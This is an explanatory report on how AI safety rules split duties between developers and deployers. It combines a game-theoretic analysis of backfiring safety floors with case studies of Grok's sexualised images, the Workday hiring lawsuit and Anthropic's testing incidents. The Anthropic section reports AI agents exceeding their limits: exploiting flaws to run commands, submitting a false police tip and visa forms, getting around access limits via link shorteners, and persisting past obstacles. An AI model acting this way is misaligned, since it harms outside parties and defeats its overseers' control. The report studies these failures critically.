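Solving the game starts with the last move, the specialist's. An extra unit of safety brings the specialist (1 − *d*)·*r* in revenue and costs it 2*c*₁·(*b*₁ − *b*₀). The specialist adds safety until the two are equal, for a total of (1 − *d*)·*r*/2*c*₁. This amount is the same whatever the developer has done, so the developer knows that each unit it adds will make the finished product one unit safer. By the same reasoning, the developer stops at *b*₀ = *d·r*/2*c*₀.

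Suppose *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ are all 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. The developer raises the product's safety to 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, bringing it to 0.5. Each company receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, so its profit is 0.1875.

Both companies would earn more if each invested 0.5, since safety would reach 1 and each would earn 0.25. But each company pays the full cost of its own work and gets only half of the revenue from it. If the developer invested 0.5, the specialist could invest its usual 0.25 and earn 0.3125, instead of the 0.25 it would earn by investing 0.5 as agreed. That would leave the developer with 0.125. The developer can foresee this, so it invests only 0.25.

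### Why a weak rule backfires

Suppose the law requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49 but sets no requirement for the developer. The rule seems harmless because the product already reaches 0.5.

If the developer invests nothing, the specialist has to do all the work. It receives 0.245 in revenue and spends 0.2401, leaving a profit of 0.0049. This is slightly better than walking away, so it complies. The developer also receives 0.245 but spends nothing, so it earns more than the 0.1875 it earned before. It therefore stops investing, and safety falls to 0.49.

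Without the rule, the developer would have lost money by doing this, because the product's safety would have fallen by the full 0.25. With the rule, the specialist has to make up nearly all of that drop, so the developer loses 0.005 in revenue and saves 0.0625 in costs. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duty on their suppliers, who may then relax their quality controls.

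Safety falls by only 2% in this example, while the specialist's profit falls by 97%. Any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 would backfire, and one just above 0.375 would reduce safety the most, by about a quarter. With a lower floor, the developer would lose more revenue than it saved. The range also depends on how the companies share revenue. If the developer received only 20%, it would invest just 0.1 without a rule and have less to save, so only floors between 0.45 and 0.5 would backfire.

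Renegotiating how the companies share revenue does not necessarily help. Laufer and colleagues let the companies learn about the 0.49 floor and then choose the split that maximised their combined profit. The developer received about 88% of the revenue and invested 0.245, but safety still fell to 0.49 and the specialist earned nothing.

### Why a rule for both works like a binding promise

A floor of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist is what economists call a commitment device. It produces the outcome the companies could not reach by agreement. The developer can invest more knowing that the specialist can't respond by doing less, and the specialist knows that the developer has to do its part.

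| Rule | Developer's investment | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Floor of 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Floor of 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Floor of 0.5 for the developer | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

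A strict rule for the specialist alone makes the product just as safe as the joint rule. But the developer then invests only enough to keep the specialist in the market, so any unexpected cost could drive the specialist out. A rule for the developer alone never backfires in this game, though here it lowers the developer's profit and achieves less safety than the joint rule. No combination of floors can raise safety above 2, because at least one company would lose money and withdraw the product.

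The headline of Yildirim's (2026) news report, *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, is therefore too broad. In the example, a floor of 0.3 would change nothing if it applied to the specialist, but would raise safety to 0.55 if it applied to the developer.

### When the results hold

For the simple game, Laufer and colleagues prove that at least one floor for the specialist backfires whenever costs rise with the square of the work and both companies receive part of the revenue. Any floor that backfires is below the safety level the companies would reach without a rule. Under the same conditions, at least one pair of floors, set slightly above what the companies would otherwise do, raises safety and both companies' profits.

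The published version adds a second quality, performance, which covers how well the product does its job. Adding *x* units of performance and *y* units of safety costs a company *p·x*² + *s·y*² + 2*k·x·y*. If *k* is positive, improving one makes the other more expensive. If it is negative, improving one makes the other cheaper. Buyers pay *r*ₓ for each unit of performance and *r* for each unit of safety. The proof that some floor backfires requires three things of both companies:

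- *k* < √(*p·s*)
- *k* < *p·r*/*r*ₓ
- *k* < *s·r*ₓ/*r*

Together, these conditions ensure that the companies would invest in both performance and safety even without a rule. For example, if *p* and *s* are 1 and buyers value safety half as much as performance, *k* must be below 0.5. With these values, the proof that a joint rule can benefit both companies also requires *k* to be above −0.5. If safety and performance reinforce each other very strongly, the market may already give the companies enough reason to invest, and a rule might raise safety without raising profits.

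The proofs show that some safety floors can backfire, but not that lawmakers are likely to choose them. When Laufer and colleagues computed results for a range of rules and revenue shares, only a narrow set of floors backfired, and their effects on safety were modest. A wider set benefited both companies.

### How realistic the assumptions are

In the game, the specialist can replace any safety work that the developer leaves out. A real scribe vendor can add a check on drug names but can't remove dangerous material from the model's training data. If the vendor can't make up for the developer's cuts, it may be unable to meet the standard, and the developer will lose a customer. This gives the developer a reason to keep investing in safety.

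Treating safety as one number can also hide harm. Suppose a standard covers only drug names. Because the vendor's check keeps the scribe within the law, the developer might cut back on accuracy training that also prevented wrong diagnoses. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that the game also leaves out the loss of safety that fine-tuning can cause. A floor for the specialist could prevent that loss, but this benefit does not appear in the game because the specialist never lowers safety there.

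The assumption that buyers pay for safety matters even more. Buyers often can't judge safety, since few developers publish the results of their risk tests when they release a model. If buyers in the example paid a tenth as much for safety, the companies would reach a safety level of only 0.05 without a rule, and no floor above that level could backfire. The danger of a floor backfiring is therefore greater for faults that customers notice and care about, such as wrong drug names, than for help with weapons, where most of the victims would not be customers.

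The game leaves out people who don't buy the product. A patient harmed by a wrong drug name does not affect either company's profit, whereas the liability model of De Chiara and colleagues counts harm to patients. Counting that harm changes which rule is best. A safety level of 1 gives the two companies the highest combined profit. If each unit of safety also spared patients harm worth 0.5, the best level for companies and patients together would be 1.5. At that level, with the work split equally, each company would earn 0.1875, the same as without any rule. Lawmakers who accepted only rules that raised profits would therefore set the required level too low.

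Enforcement is perfect in the game, so the specialist either meets the floor or leaves the market. In practice, it might ignore the rule and add only its usual 0.25. If the developer had already stopped investing, safety would then be 0.25, half the level without a rule. A developer that expected the specialist to ignore the rule would keep investing, because it would earn only 0.125 if it stopped. With the 0.49 floor, the developer gains from stopping if it thinks the specialist is more than about 52% likely to comply. If developers trust a rule that regulators fail to enforce, safety could therefore fall much further than in the original example.

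Competition between developers should make free-riding harder. Under the 0.49 floor, switching to a rival developer that invested 0.25 for the same share of revenue would raise the specialist's profit from 0.0049 to 0.1875, a strong reason to switch. Laufer and colleagues accept that competition could reduce backfiring. How much it helps will depend on whether specialists can compare how safe different models are and afford to retest their product on a new one.

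### A model in which weak rules do not backfire

Different assumptions can remove this effect. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one developer that serves several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use its AI model in their customer service chatbots. The paper assumes that safety work reduces the cost of accidents and that each extra batch of training data helps less than the one before. Under these assumptions, minimum safety levels for either the developer or the companies increase investment in safety, and weak rules do not backfire.

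Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues simplifying costs and not directly modelling downstream competition and bargaining. The order of events may matter too. The companies in Laufer and colleagues' game settle their revenue shares before the developer invests, while those in Tsoy's negotiate fees afterwards, so a developer that has neglected safety may have to accept a lower fee.

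In both models, a developer may invest too little when other companies receive part of the benefit. Tsoy also finds that competition generally leads the downstream companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. Very strict rules can reduce profits enough to slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, such as a chatbot giving bad advice about a cancelled booking, and excludes catastrophic risks.

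### What would count as evidence

To show that a rule for specialists alone had backfired in a real market, researchers would need to observe three changes after it took effect: the developer did less safety work, the specialists' products clustered just above the legal minimum, and the finished products became less safe than similar products not covered by the rule. The comparison is needed because a developer might cut its safety spending for other reasons, such as a shortage of money. If only the first two changes occurred, the developer would be free-riding, but the rule would not have backfired.

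Nobody appears to have measured this effect for AI. Laufer and colleagues say there are few observable examples of how AI safety rules affect companies, and look to other industries for comparison. In the 1990s, US courts held the internet company Prodigy liable for its users' posts because it moderated them, while its competitor CompuServe escaped liability because it did not. Congress then passed Section 230, which protects internet companies from such claims, partly out of concern that they would otherwise stop moderating. This is good evidence that a badly designed rule can discourage care, but penalising the company that took more care is different from letting one company rely on another's legal duty.

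Amazon's delivery network is a closer comparison. Journalists documented fatal crashes involving delivery firms that Amazon had hired and pressured with strict policies. Amazon denied liability and said the contractors were responsible. A powerful company can influence safety while leaving the legal duties to smaller ones, as the developer does in the game. The crashes do not show that the roads would have been safer without those duties, so they are not evidence of backfiring.

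The EU's staggered dates may provide a better test, because vendors of hiring tools take on their main duties in December 2027, while model developers still have no specific duty to prevent biased hiring. Researchers could start now by giving the leading models and finished hiring tools the same set of invented CVs every few months. They would also need a comparison group, such as tools sold only outside the EU, though many of those may run on the same models.

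## Three harms traced through every party

The game-theoretic models treat the developer and the company that builds on its model as separate firms, each hoping the other will pay for safety. With the chatbot Grok, one corporate group did both jobs and also ran the social network where the harm spread. Thousands of employers relied on a single supplier, the software company Workday, which was sued. When an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia, Anthropic was testing its own model, and the police were not its customers.

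### Sexualised images made with Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI develops Grok and has owned the social network X since March 2025. In late December 2025, X began letting users edit any picture on the network with Grok. People replied to photographs of women, and some of children, asking Grok to show the subjects in bikinis or transparent clothes, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. The estimate did not measure how many of these images showed real people without their consent.

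As the developer, xAI could have trained the model to refuse these requests, or checked each edited picture before releasing it. A model cannot verify whether the person in a photograph has consented, but refusing all such requests would block little legitimate work, because few people have a good reason to undress a stranger in a photograph. As the deployer, X could have let people edit only pictures of themselves, or kept the results private. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama all refused similar requests from Reuters reporters, so other companies had already found workable safeguards.

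| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India's IT ministry | Gave X 72 hours to report what it was doing about the images |
| 5 January | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | Asked X for an urgent explanation |
| 8 January | European Commission | Ordered X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of the year |
| 9 January | X | Limited image requests in posts to paying users |
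| 10 and 11 January | Indonesia, then Malaysia | Blocked Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom | Opened a formal investigation of X |
| 14 January | X | Announced that Grok on X would no longer put real people in revealing clothes |
| 14 January | California's attorney general | Opened an investigation of xAI |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opened a formal investigation under the EU's law on online platforms |
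| 3 February | French prosecutors | Searched X's offices in Paris |

The first restriction made users easier to trace because they had to give payment details, but it also meant X was selling the ability to make these images. The broader restriction came about three weeks after the editing feature launched, and within days of two national blocks and Ofcom's investigation. The timing suggests outside pressure mattered.

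The restrictions also worked poorly at first. Reuters reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and their colleagues, all clothed, and sometimes told it that the person pictured had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and for 29 of 43 late in the month.

A national block was the fastest measure a government could take, but it cut off everyone who used Grok for something else. Both countries restored access within about three weeks, after X promised safeguards. In Britain, Ofcom could investigate X because the law covered it as a network where people share content. Ofcom said it could not investigate images that people made in Grok's separate app, although the app belonged to the same group and ran the same model.

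Common ownership should have made prevention easier, because the group could see the request, the image and the post, and could change the model without anyone's permission. But it also meant that no independent deployer decided whether to offer the model to the public. A newspaper choosing an image editor could have tested Grok, disliked the results and bought a rival product, whereas X was unlikely to reject a model made by its own parent company.

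### The EU ban on nudification

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, before the scandal, mainly to simplify the AI Act. The text negotiators agreed on in May 2026 included the ban on making sexual images of people without their consent. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the ban to the outrage over Grok. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the law through the European Parliament, said nudifier apps affect "overwhelmingly women" and serve to humiliate and degrade them.

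The EU signed the law on 8 July and published it on 24 July, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act’s Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026). The ban took effect on 2 December, 11 months after the images spread. That is quick for EU legislation, but until then the people in the photographs had to rely on older laws and X's own restrictions.

The ban's requirement for reasonable preventive measures matters for a general product like Grok because its owner could say it never intended people to make such images. After January 2026, xAI could hardly call this use unforeseeable. Authorities and courts will have to interpret "reasonable", but a safeguard that failed in two-thirds of Reuters' later tests would be hard to defend. For a large company, the AI Act's maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

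The ban has little direct effect on the individuals who ask for the images. Under the AI Act, someone who uses a system for personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer, so a man who uses one at home to make a nude image from a colleague's photograph does not break the ban. His conduct is a matter for national criminal law. In Britain, which is outside the EU, creating such images without consent became an offence in February 2026.

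### Apps built on open-weight image models

xAI could change Grok for everyone at once. The developer of an open-weight image model cannot, so its best opportunity is before release, when it can leave sexual images out of the training data. Stability AI tried this with Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. Many users disliked the new model, partly for other reasons, and kept using the older one.

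The operator of a nudification website adapts such a model and sells the results, so it is both a downstream developer and a deployer. Guidance will not stop an operator that earns money from the harm, so authorities have to find it and force it to stop. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification sites, which had attracted 200 million visits in six months. By June 2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California. This was progress, but it took ten months, and anyone with the same model files can open another site.

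The EU ban makes the legal argument against these sites simple, because they exist to make the images. But the operator may be anonymous or outside Europe, so authorities may achieve more through the companies that a site needs to reach customers, such as payment firms, app stores, search engines and advertising networks. These companies cannot alter the model, but each can make the business less profitable.

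### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. In February 2023 he sued Workday in a federal court in California, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied, which suggested that no person had read his application. Workday denies discriminating and says that its customers control their hiring decisions.

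Mobley's own record is weak evidence of discrimination. If 200 equally qualified people apply for each job, an applicant has about a 61% chance of missing out on 100 jobs in a row even if nobody discriminates. To detect bias, somebody has to compare outcomes for many applicants from different groups.

| Party | What it could see | What it might lack |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | His own applications and rejections | Other people's results, and how the software scored him |
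| Employer | Its own applicants and its final decisions | Results from other employers, and knowledge of how the software works |
| Workday | How its software worked, and its recommendations for many employers | Applicants' ethnicity or disability, and employers' reasons for their decisions |
| Regulator | Whatever it can require the companies to hand over | A reason to ask, until somebody complains |

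Workday was in the best position to find a small but widespread bias. It told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period covered by the age claims. It could have checked whether its tools scored older applicants lower, perhaps estimating age from graduation dates where it had no birth dates. Employers could have switched off any automatic rejections and had staff review a sample of the applicants the software ranked lowest.

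US discrimination law applies to employers, employment agencies and their agents, so the court had to decide whether a software supplier could be any of these. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, because it did not find workers for employers. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. But she allowed Mobley to argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because he had plausibly alleged that they delegated part of their traditional hiring work to software that recommended some applicants and rejected others. A spreadsheet that only sorts applicants by the employer's own criteria takes no part in the decision.

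This makes it much easier to bring a claim about a shared tool. Mobley can sue the company that knows how the software works and seek its records, instead of suing more than 100 employers that each hold a small part of the evidence. Suppliers also have a reason to look for bias across their customers, because they can no longer assume that only the employer will be liable.

In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for people aged 40 or over who had applied since September 2020 to join the age claim. Workday objected that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to keep applicants from learning about the case. In July she extended the group to people screened by HiredScore, an AI product that Workday had bought in 2024, and told Workday to identify the customers that had switched it on. None of these rulings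 decided whether the software discriminated.

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley's argument about agents in April 2024, but a year later President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases of "disparate impact", where a practice disadvantages a group, even without proof of intent. Mobley's remaining claims are of this kind, and the order made private lawsuits like his more important.

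Some local rules require more. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires employers to get an independent bias audit of certain automated hiring tools each year and publish a summary. The audits cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age. Researchers who checked 391 employers found published audits from only 18. The others may not have broken the law, because it exempts tools that play only a small part in decisions, and employers decide whether theirs qualify. California's rules, in force since October 2025, count companies that screen applicants for an employer as its agents, and require businesses to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years. California began drafting them before Lin's 2024 ruling, so the lawsuit was at most one influence.

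The case concerns foundation models only indirectly. Mobley began applying for jobs in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and the claims focus on tools that score or rank applicants, which can be built without a foundation model. Workday also supplied its own software, so the court did not have to divide responsibility between a vendor and a separate model developer.

If a vendor built a similar tool on a rented language model, Lin's reasoning would probably apply to the vendor, because employers would have delegated hiring work to its tool. That reasoning would be harder to extend to the model's developer, which might not know that anyone was using its model to choose staff.

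### Anthropic's models on real websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed four kinds of misbehaviour. The company's models had used software flaws to run commands on servers, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

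Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes the case that attracted most attention. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description", although the page contained no description of the killer. It left the name and contact fields blank.

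Anthropic was both the developer and the deployer, so it controlled every safeguard on the testing side. It told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything "destructive", but it did not forbid submitting forms. A better instruction might not have been enough. In a related test, Anthropic told Claude to stop before the final step, and it still submitted forms several times because it wrongly predicted that another confirmation page would follow. Software that blocked submissions, or an offline copy of the website, would have prevented real submissions despite this error.

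Anthropic had the transcript throughout, but it took 72 days to find the false tip and another nine to tell the police. It began reviewing old tests in July but, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), started with cybersecurity tests and left those it considered lower-risk until last. That order was sensible for a manual review, but an automatic alert for any form sent to a police or government website could have found the tip the night it was sent. Novaknown also relays reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, 19 of them in August. If Anthropic had found the tip in July, it might have prevented most of these applications.

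Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and shut down the test. Anthropic says it told the police on 8 October, as soon as its technical review was complete, but the police give the date as 7 October. Anthropic could have warned them the day it found the tip and sent the details later. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the police department calls the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

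### Why the police could do little

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in their records, marked as spam. Their filter had kept it from investigators, which is largely why the incident did so little harm. Another department's filter might have let it through, and a detective could have spent hours looking for a witness who did not exist.

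The department could not easily have made its form safer. Witnesses to a murder may be afraid to give their names, so requiring identification would have lost real tips as well as false ones. A blank name was not suspicious in itself, and without contact details nobody could call the witness back. Anthropic says that Claude seems to have been producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. That may help the company decide how to retrain the model, but the department received only the text, which looked like a statement from a witness.

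The police also had no contract with Anthropic and no access to its test records. A customer can threaten to leave a supplier or read its own agent's logs, but an outsider can do neither. Even after learning of the tip, the department would have had little basis to sue, since nobody was hurt and its systems were not damaged. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe, while experts say US law may not cover rogue agents.

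In *They can book trips and manage work projects*, Chesterman (2026) argues that the law can deal with many of AI agents' mistakes, but faces harder questions when people lose control of the agents they delegate to. In Philadelphia, Anthropic was clearly responsible because it had set the task and run the test. The larger problem was that nobody outside the company could find out what had happened.

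No regulator appears to have had a chance to intervene before Anthropic came forward. California's SB 53 requires reports of critical safety incidents, but a false tip that injured nobody seems far from the catastrophes the law addresses. Lawmakers could require developers to notify affected outsiders within, say, 72 hours of discovering an incident. That would have cut the nine-day delay to three days, but it would not have shortened the 72 days before it. A useful rule would also have to make companies monitor what their agents do on other people's systems.

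### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic notified the agencies involved, briefed the White House, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. It also moved some tests offline and began transferring its internal agents to more tightly contained systems. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's new tools blocked every case in the report when it tested them. This is encouraging, but the company already knew what those cases looked like, and the next one may be different. Offline tests protect outsiders better, but may reveal less about how a model behaves on real websites.

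Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", meaning that a model works around an obstacle instead of stopping. It is changing its training to make this less common, but accepts that training alone is not yet enough. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, welcomed the disclosure and said it showed the need for independent verification. Google, by contrast, disclosed an incident involving its Gemini model only after the Wall Street Journal approached it. Gemini had guessed its way into the websites of three real companies during a security test in May.

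### Five harms compared

The table covers the three harms above, plus false medical advice and help with biological weapons. Each cell gives the strongest measure available to the party and the main limit on that measure. For biased hiring, "developer" means the company that builds the screening tool.

| Harm | Developer | Deployer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images of real people | Make the model refuse to undress photographs, but others can remove this from an open-weight model | Let users edit only their own pictures, but a site that profits from the images will not do this | Ban tools without reasonable safeguards, but operators may be anonymous or abroad |
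| Biased hiring | Compare results across all customers, but data on age or ethnicity may be missing | Review a sample of rejected applicants, but a small employer may have too few to see a pattern | Require independent audits, but employers may decide that the rule does not cover their tool |
| Unintended actions on real websites | Test agents on offline copies, but these are less realistic than live sites | Block risky actions in software, but someone has to foresee which actions are risky | Require monitoring and prompt notice to outsiders, but companies can hide what only they can see |
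| Help with biological weapons | Filter the training data, but users can supply the missing text | Verify users who need advanced biology tools, but attackers can choose another service | Test models and restrict dangerous ones before release, but nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded |
| False medical advice | Correct claims that are wrong for every patient, but the model may not know the patient's condition | Have a clinician check advice against the patient's record, but clinicians may trust wrong advice | Set safety standards for medical products, but general chatbots may fall outside them |
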